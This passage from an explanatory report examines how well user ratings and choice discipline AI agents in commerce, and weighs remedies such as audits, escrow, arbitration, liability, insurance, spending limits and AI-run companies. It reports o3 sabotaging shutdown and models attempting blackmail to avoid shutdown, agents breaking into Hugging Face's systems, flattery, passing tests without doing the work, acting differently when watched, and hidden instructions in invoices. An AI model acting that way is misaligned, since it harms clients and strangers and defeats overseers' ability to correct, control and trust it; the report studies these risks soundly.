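| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Average rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

All three models preferred better-rated products, which a reputation system depends on. But they may trust ratings too much. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, an average of 50 ratings has a random error of about 0.14 stars, so a difference of 0.1 can easily be chance. The models also favoured products with more reviews, and for GPT-4.1, having twice as many reviews offset a 37% higher price. Buyers like these make faking reviews more profitable where a fake review costs less than a cent, as on some of the blockchains described earlier.

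Position mattered as much as reputation. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first was worth about as much as halving its price. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the bias, and it remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page. Whoever arranges the list or awards the badge therefore strongly influences which sellers succeed. A directory could use that influence to benefit clients by favouring agents with good test results, but it could also sell the top places.

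Sellers can also tailor their product descriptions to buyer agents. The researchers had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer agent, without inventing any features. In three quarters of cases this made no significant difference, but in the rest it often increased the product's market share substantially, by up to 23.6 percentage points. Newer models are better at simple choices where one product is clearly best, but they still have strong position biases. These biases differ between versions, so an update to buyers' models can change which products sell even if no seller has changed anything.

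Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the value of an unsupported claim in money. They showed models two equivalent products and added a sentence to one of them, such as "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the wordings won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal, but the price increase needed to offset them ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

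On a $40-a-month invoice check, 21.4% is about $8.50. A boast that costs nothing could therefore earn a careful operator many times the 30-cent premium that was enough to keep him honest in the example in the section on incentives. The tests involved headphones and coffee machines, and a model may be right to give some weight to a claim that might be true. But if sellers know that buyers' models never check such claims, there is little reason to expect the claims to stay true.

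Buyer agents can also overlook a seller's incentive to cheat. In the expert-services market described earlier, Erlei and Meub found that buyer agents chose mainly by price and did not consider which treatment earned the seller more. Sales were also more concentrated among a few sellers than when people played the same game.

### Agents that hire other agents

An agent that needs help with part of a job may have even less information than a shopper. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) explains that when an agent selects a tool through MCP, the model receives each tool's name, description and required inputs. It doesn't receive information about how the tool works, so it can distinguish similar tools only by how their makers describe them. *BiasBusters* (2025) found that models favour some tools over others that do exactly the same job, either because of which tools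 they are or because of where they appear in the list.

Better information can help. In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 11 models pass parts of their work to one another. They first measured each model on seven skills, such as finding information or following a company's policy. Then they varied what the choosing model knew about the others and counted how often it picked the one with the best record for the skill it needed.

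| Information about the other models | Best model chosen |
|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% |
| Makers' claims and public rankings | 7.5% |
| Summaries by models that had read the test logs | 15.5% |
| Measured results, supplied at the start | 20.8% |
| Measured results, looked up when needed | 29.5% |

Showing measured results doubled the share of good choices, while claims and rankings from public sources made choices worse than they were with names alone. This supports the idea that agents can use a track record if somebody collects a good one. Giving the model the same results at the start was less effective, perhaps because they were buried among other instructions by the time it needed them.

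Even with the best information, the models chose wrongly about 70% of the time and did no better on their overall tasks than before. They may have delegated too rarely to make a difference. When given only names, they asked for help about 2 times per 100 tasks in one set and 41 times in another. Gao and colleagues estimate that perfect delegation could have raised success rates by 15 to 31 percentage points.

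The models also chose models from their own developer 1.5 to 3.7 times as often as chance would predict. If the invoice firm's buyer agent has the same preference, it may favour Abacus because both run on models from the same developer. The buyer agent could also share Abacus's blind spots and miss its mistakes.

### When users do choose well

User choice works best when clients can check the results. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) suggests that people can safely leave a decision to an agent when they can state their preferences clearly, verify the outcome easily and tolerate a mistake. Reordering printer paper meets all three conditions, unlike planning a honeymoon. A client who orders paper and receives none will notice, complain and go elsewhere, much as eBay's buyers turned away from sellers after a first bad rating.

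Software can be similar if the client has good tests. But a model that has learned to pass checks without doing the work may do the same with these tests, so the client should hide some of them from the agent.

Clients who can't check anything may still benefit from those who can. Suppose Abacus charges $50 a month, and careful work costs its operator $40 while careless work costs $35. With 100 clients, he earns $1,000 a month if he is careful and $1,500 if he is careless and nobody leaves. Now suppose some clients are experts who test the agent and leave if it is careless. If 40 of the 100 do so, careless work earns only $900, so he does careful work for everyone. In general, the share of expert clients has to exceed

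(cost of careful work − cost of careless work) / (price − cost of careless work).

Here that is 5/15, or one third. If careless work cost only $10, three quarters of the clients would have to be experts.

Inexpert clients get this protection only if the operator treats all clients alike. A restaurant would find it hard to cook one soup for critics and another for everyone else, but Abacus's operator could easily run a strong model for clients who plant errors and a cheap one for those who never check. It would help if a directory also mixed test invoices into ordinary clients' real work, as suggested earlier for newcomers.

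## Which harms does user choice leave out, and what can cover them?

If a directory mixed test invoices into ordinary work, clients would learn more about how well each agent serves them, but not about what it does to other people on their behalf. Switching agents gives little protection if every agent on offer has the same fault. A record of small jobs may reveal little about how an agent will behave when it controls a large sum.

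### When the user gains and a stranger loses

Arbel and colleagues begin their article with a story set in 2030. A householder accepts an AI assistant's offer to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and consults other companies' agents, and together they improve the connection by 60%. The householder would probably give the assistant five stars, until two FBI agents come to the door three months later. The home network has been using other networks nearby, including a defence contractor's, because an AI system got into them by trying default passwords.

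Agents have already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking part in OpenAI's own security test. Hugging Face had not hired the agents, so it could not have avoided the break-in by reading reviews or punished them by taking its business elsewhere.

A market can even reward an agent for harming strangers. Suppose the invoice firm also pays Cobalt $100 a month to find new customers. Cobalt sends 10,000 unwanted emails containing an invented recommendation, and five people place orders that earn the firm $2,000. If the other 9,995 recipients each waste ten seconds, they lose about 28 hours in total, and some may believe the recommendation. The firm gives Cobalt an excellent review. An honest agent that finds two customers looks worse, so other firms that use the record are more likely to choose Cobalt.

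Similarly, in the simulated second-hand market, agents told to exploit other traders earned more than the rest. Buyers there could have protected themselves by refusing bad goods, but the people who received Cobalt's emails couldn't do the same because they weren't being offered a deal.

A directory could also accept complaints from outsiders. However, one of the main defences against fake reviews is to accept them only from paying clients, which excludes outsiders. If the directory drops that rule for complaints, Cobalt's operator can file a hundred complaints from invented people to ruin Birch's reputation.

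### Many names, one model

Nearly all of the best-known agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a directory could list hundreds of agents that read an invoice in only a few different ways.

Having a second agent check the same work is a common precaution, but it helps less when both agents share a weakness. Suppose Abacus and Birch each miss 10% of errors, and the firm pays both to check every invoice. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors will get past both. If half of each agent's misses come from a weakness in the model they share, about 5.3% will. If all of their misses come from that weakness, the second agent will catch nothing the first missed.

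Attackers can exploit a weakness that many agents share. A dishonest supplier who found a hidden instruction that worked on one model could put it in invoices to every firm whose agent used that model.

An OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users was a mild example of a shared failure. One change in training affected many people at once. The problem ended because OpenAI withdrew the update, not because users gradually moved to a better assistant.

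A good reputation system could make firms more likely to fail at the same time. If every firm sensibly picks the agent with the best record, most may end up relying on the same model. Each would have a slightly lower risk of an ordinary mistake, but a flaw in that model could affect them all at once. No single firm has much reason to pay extra for an unusual model, because most of the benefit would go to others.

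### Large sums and unwatched moments

Most of an agent's record comes from ordinary work. Suppose Abacus has handled 5,000 small invoices and three invoices for more than $50,000, all without a mistake. A user can be 95% confident that its failure rate on small invoices is at most 0.06%. If Abacus treats large invoices differently, the user has only those three to go on, and can be 95% confident only that its failure rate on large invoices is at most 63%.

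An operator may have a reason to behave differently when more money is at stake, because a single betrayal can then be worthwhile, as in *Tempting the Agent*. It is less clear whether AI models themselves respond to higher stakes, but in some tests their conduct depended on what they were told about the consequences.

Arbel and colleagues describe experiments from 2025 in which Palisade Research tested whether models would prevent their own shutdown. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the instructions told it to let "the machine" shut down instead of "yourself". When the researchers added that the machine held the only copy of the model, which would never run again, the models that had already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that, under certain conditions, models attempted blackmail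 to avoid shutdown.

These tests show that a sentence or two about what is at stake can change a model's behaviour, and hundreds of routine batches would never have included such a sentence. But the tests were artificial, used models that are now old, and concerned the model's survival rather than a client's money, so they do not show that Abacus would steal a $50,000 payment.

An agent may also behave worse when nobody is checking, either because its model detects tests or because its operator runs a better model for clients who plant errors to test the agent. In either case, the clients who check most carefully write the most misleading reviews, because they have seen the agent only at its best.

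### What each remedy can reach

Several remedies could cover part of what ratings miss, but none covers everything.

| Remedy | Harm to outsiders | Shared failure | Conduct that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside tests and audits | If testers look for it | Can reveal it early | If the agent can't recognise the test |
| Payment held until approval | No | If the evaluator uses a different model | Only if the evaluator notices |
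| Agreed dispute process | No | Settles individual claims | After the loss |
| Liability | If victims can prove it | If somebody can pay | After the loss |
| Insurance | Pays some victims | Hard to insure | After the loss |
| Limits set in advance | Some kinds | Caps each user's loss | Up to the limit |

### Tests and audits by outsiders

Outside testers can create the situations that an agent's record lacks. They could ask an agent to recover money from suppliers, then count the complaints it invents. They could show it the same suspicious invoice twice, once for $500 and once for $500,000. They could also give every agent in a directory the same set of difficult invoices and publish which agents fail on the same ones. A firm that wanted a second opinion could then choose two agents that fail on different invoices.

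Such tests make users' choices better informed, but somebody has to pay for them. If the operator pays, the tester has a reason to be lenient. If clients pay, each client would rather wait for another to buy the report. Testing also helps the suppliers only if clients care about the results or a directory removes agents that fail.

A law signed in July 2026 makes Illinois the first US state to require independent safety audits of frontier AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks. From 1 January 2028, each must also hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows that framework. The developer and auditor may not have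 a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

The developer must publish a summary and an edited copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, such as a developer's failure to follow its own framework, and up to $3 million for later ones. People harmed by a model can't sue under the Act.

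The invoice firm will learn very little about Abacus from the audits. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer could pass every audit with a model that misses duplicate invoices, and the law doesn't cover Abacus's two-person operator.

The audits are more useful against shared failures and harm to strangers. One audit covers the developer of a model that thousands of agents may use, and it includes the risk of cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The law firm Akerman described the bill as a "buyer beware" transparency requirement that leaves judgement to the public, with the audit as an added check. But the fines apply even if no buyer reads the report, so the law partly replaces user choice as well as informing it. However,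 each developer writes its own framework, and vague promises may be the easiest to keep.

### Holding the payment until someone checks the work

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft Ethereum standard for holding a client's payment in escrow. The invoice firm would create a job with a deadline and name Abacus as the provider and someone as the evaluator. Once the two sides agree on a price, the firm pays, say, $50 into a program on the blockchain. Abacus does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a digital fingerprint. From then on, only the evaluator can approve the work, which pays Abacus's operator, or reject it, which refunds the firm. If the evaluator does neither before the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

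The firm therefore doesn't have to trust Abacus with its $50, but both sides have to trust the evaluator. The standard allows the firm to be its own evaluator, so it could reject good work and still keep it. An independent evaluator could be dishonest too, and neither side can appeal. In the standard's sample code, the evaluator can earn a fee only by approving the work, which gives it a reason to approve bad work.

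Developers are trying to make evaluators more reliable. In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one developer described an evaluator that uses Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek to judge each job. In a test, two of the models approved the work and one found too little evidence, so the evaluator rejected it. Using models from three companies reduces the risk that the evaluator misses the same errors as the agent. Another participant suggested that evaluators put up a stake and that the system assign them partly at random, so that a client can't pick a friend as evaluator.

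Evaluating a job well can cost more than the job itself. Reid and colleagues point out that software can check code, but checking legal work takes a qualified practitioner. Escrow also protects only the fee, so if Abacus misses a $9,000 duplicate and the evaluator notices, the firm gets back only its $50. The evaluator also has no particular reason to consider strangers, so it would probably approve Cobalt's email campaign because it brought in customers.

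Escrow can improve an agent's record as well as protect the payment. Crapis and colleagues recommend turning completed and rejected jobs into ratings on ERC-8004. These ratings would be better evidence than a review from someone who may never have hired the agent. But one person could still control the client, the provider and the evaluator, and pay himself for work that was never done.

### Agreeing in advance how to settle disputes

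If the firm and Abacus's operator disagree about what the agent promised, they first have to establish which terms they accepted. The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that helps companies settle disputes outside court, launched a standard for this in June 2026 with the blockchain company Integra Ledger. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that the buyer's agent retrieves the seller's terms before paying and checks them against a digital fingerprint. The terms can specify the governing law and how to settle disputes. The payment record includes the fingerprint and each side keeps a copy of the terms, so either can later show which version applied without relying on the other's files.

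The protocol is free, but the parties have to pay for any arbitration, and the association earns money from providing it. The association acknowledges that the protocol does not itself make an agreement enforceable. Its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol does not fix model mistakes or settle whether an agent had authority to make the deal.

Arbitration over a one-cent payment makes no sense. For large numbers of small payments, the Legal Context Protocol's advisory *Level 4* suggests checking delivery before or during settlement. Automation could also make arbitration cheaper. The association uses AI to analyse documents and draft proposals but leaves the final decision to people. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that it is unclear how much automation federal arbitration law allows. An AI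 arbitrator could also use the same model as the agent it is judging and make the same mistakes.

The protocol makes choice better informed, because a buyer agent can refuse any seller whose terms offer no way to recover a loss. Arbitration is usually private, though, so the outcome of a dispute may not help the next client. The protocol also doesn't help a supplier who receives Cobalt's invented complaints, because the supplier never agreed to Cobalt's terms.

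### Making operators pay

The supplier may be able to go to court instead. Liability deters an operator from harming people who will never rate him only if he expects to pay more than he gains. Suppose an invented complaint costs a supplier $1,000 and earns Cobalt's operator $300 in extra fees, and suppliers can prove the deception one time in four. If he only has to repay the $1,000, each complaint costs him $250 on average, so he still profits. To deter him, courts would have to make him pay more than $1,200 each time a supplier proves its case.

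Courts could also hold the invoice firm responsible for what Cobalt does on its behalf. This liability would work through user choice because the firm would share the stranger's loss. It would then have to ask how Cobalt saves it so much money, and would have a reason to choose an honest agent.

Shared failures often cause each victim only a small loss. If a faulty model costs 500 firms $150 each, none is likely to hire a lawyer, although together they have lost $75,000. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the possibility of class actions over errors that agents repeat across thousands or millions of transactions. The firms would still have to find someone who is liable and can pay. The operators may be too small to pay, and the developer may argue that it never promised its model could read invoices.

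Insurance helps when the operator can't afford to compensate the people he harms. He pays a premium, some of which he passes on to clients, and the insurer compensates those people. The premium could also inform clients. If an insurer charged Cobalt's operator $2,000 for cover that cost Birch's operator $200, the firm would learn that the insurer considered Cobalt riskier, and it wouldn't be relying on what either operator had written about himself. But insurers need data on past losses, and nobody files a claim for a duplicate that goes unnoticed.

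Shared models make agents hard to insure. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 operators, each with a 1% chance a year of a $100,000 claim. If their agents fail independently, the insurer can expect to pay about $1 million a year, and the chance of paying more than $2 million is below 1 in 500. If all the agents use one model and fail together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays $100 million in about one year in 100 and nothing in the others. It would have to hold far more money in reserve, charge more, or refuse to cover that kind of failure.

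Insurance also gives an operator less reason to be careful, so policies usually make him bear part of each loss. They commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing too, so Cobalt's victims could get nothing. If the law made insurance compulsory, insurers would make some of users' choices for them, because an operator that no insurer would cover could not do business.

### Limits on what an agent may do

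Limits can prevent a loss rather than compensate for it afterwards. Suppose the invoice firm lets Abacus pay suppliers. The bank allows Abacus to pay out at most $5,000 a day, refers any invoice above $2,000 to a person, and blocks payments to accounts that nobody has approved. If the owner reviews the payments every five working days, Abacus can misspend at most $25,000 between reviews, regardless of its record or what it would do with a larger sum.

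If 20 of the firm's 400 monthly invoices exceed the limit and each takes three minutes to approve, this protection takes an hour a month. The owner may get used to clicking "approve", and a fraudster who learns the limit can stay under it by sending several invoices for $1,900.

Limits work best when someone other than the agent enforces them. A paper by the identity company Idemia, as described by Biometric Update, argues that an agent's permissions should be narrow, temporary and revocable. Under the proposal by Arbel and colleagues, a public registry could list each agent's permissions, so that a supplier's software would reject an order above the agent's limit, as a card terminal declines a card that is over its limit. An agent that finds a flaw in the software can still get around such checks, as happened at Hugging Face.

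A spending limit also doesn't prevent deception. The firm could restrict Cobalt to 50 emails a day, but no simple rule can distinguish a genuine complaint from an invented one. If 500 firms with the same limits all use one faulty model, they could together lose $12.5 million in a week. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions between different organisations' agents, which no single organisation's controls can cover.

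Hu and colleagues would rely on limits and live monitoring instead of reputation. Limits can replace user choice in protecting against the worst losses, since they apply to whichever agent the firm hires. But an agent that can't steal may still be bad at finding duplicates, and the firm needs some kind of record to discover that.

### Companies that AIs would run

Most of these remedies penalise people, but Arbel and colleagues also want penalties to reach the AI system that made the decision. That system is hard to identify when an agent consists of many short-lived copies. They illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishment will never change what Betty does.

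One proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would record its owners and its public cryptographic key. The owners would give the matching private key to an AI manager, which could issue limited permissions to other agents. For example, one agent might be allowed to read network settings but not change them, and another to spend up to $100. Anyone dealing with the company could check an agent's permission against the registry.

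Any action taken with a valid permission would count as the company's own, so the company could not blame a subordinate agent. If Abacus were an A-corp and stole from a client, the client could sue Abacus and take its money, including the money Abacus needed to buy computing power. Arbel and colleagues argue that AI managers would protect this money by sharing control only with agents they expected to have the same goals, and that companies whose managers chose badly would run out of money and close. A court would not have to work out how many AI systems a company contained.

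The argument depends on AI managers changing the conduct that caused a penalty. In the experiment on false product claims, the AI sellers hardly did this without a reminder. Those sellers ran on older models, but an A-corp's manager might respond to fines the same way.

An A-corp might also have too little money to compensate its victims. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they have invested. An A-corp with $5,000 that causes $100,000 of damage would leave its victims $95,000 short. Courts could make the owners pay more if they had put in too little money, used the company to hide a fraud or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. Arbel and colleagues chose limited liability partly to encourage people to use A-corps, and would accept stricter rules if experience showed a need for them.

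Proponents of A-corps expect many users to prefer dealing with these companies, since a client could check that one had enough money to cover a loss. That would make user choice better informed. But they do not think choice is enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would eventually require agents that act in public to belong to an A-corp, and require businesses to check that they do. A lighter version of the requirement would cover only areas such as finance, health care and driving.

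One objection is that an AI system might behave well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave, and that owning a company would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could watch and confiscate an A-corp's wealth, whereas an AI system without a legal way to earn money would gather it in secret. They add that other A-corps would have a reason to help stop a dangerous one, because they profit from a stable legal system. But courts would confiscate the wealth only after the harm had happened, and if an A-corp behaves differently when the stakes rise, its clean history is no more reassuring than Abacus's.

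### The case against adding much

Every check has a fixed cost, which takes a larger share of a small operator's income. Suppose an annual audit costs $20,000. If Abacus has 40 clients paying $50 a month, the audit takes $20,000 of its $24,000 income. A competitor with 4,000 clients would spend less than 1% of its income on the same audit. Illinois avoids this problem by exempting developers with revenue of $500 million or less, but that leaves small operators unchecked.

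Large companies may be more open to rules than one would expect. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. Companies have a legitimate reason to want one, since one set of rules is easier to follow than fifty. But if established companies shape the rules around what they already do, the rules may be harder for newcomers to meet.

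Remedies also create new gatekeepers. In the sample code for ERC-8183, an administrator can replace the whole program and raise the fees to 100% of a payment, even after the client has paid in. Whoever controlled a compulsory registry of A-corps would have even more power, because removing a company could put it out of business.

Certificates can mislead in much the same way as scores. From 2028, Abacus's operator may be able to advertise truthfully that his agent runs on a model from an independently audited developer, and clients could easily take this as evidence that Abacus is good at checking invoices. The American Arbitration Association says that publishing terms through its protocol signals that a company stands behind them, but companies write those terms themselves, and Abacus's terms could limit any compensation to $50.

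Rules can also fall behind the agents they cover. Illinois's first audits will come about a year and a half after the governor signed the law. Developers can replace a model within months, so a yearly report could describe a model that clients no longer use. The Illinois audits should go out of date more slowly because they check how a developer manages risk rather than how one model performs. The American Arbitration Association's *The Missing Layer in AI-Driven Commerce* argues more broadly that existing systems for settling disputes assume the parties are people whose identity and intentions can be established.

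These objections are most persuasive where clients can protect themselves. If the invoice firm wants a cheap, unaudited agent and limits how much the agent can spend, a compulsory audit may do little except raise the price. But the suppliers who receive Cobalt's invented complaints can't refuse to deal with it as a client can. Sparing Cobalt's operator the cost of an audit may leave those suppliers with the losses the complaints cause.
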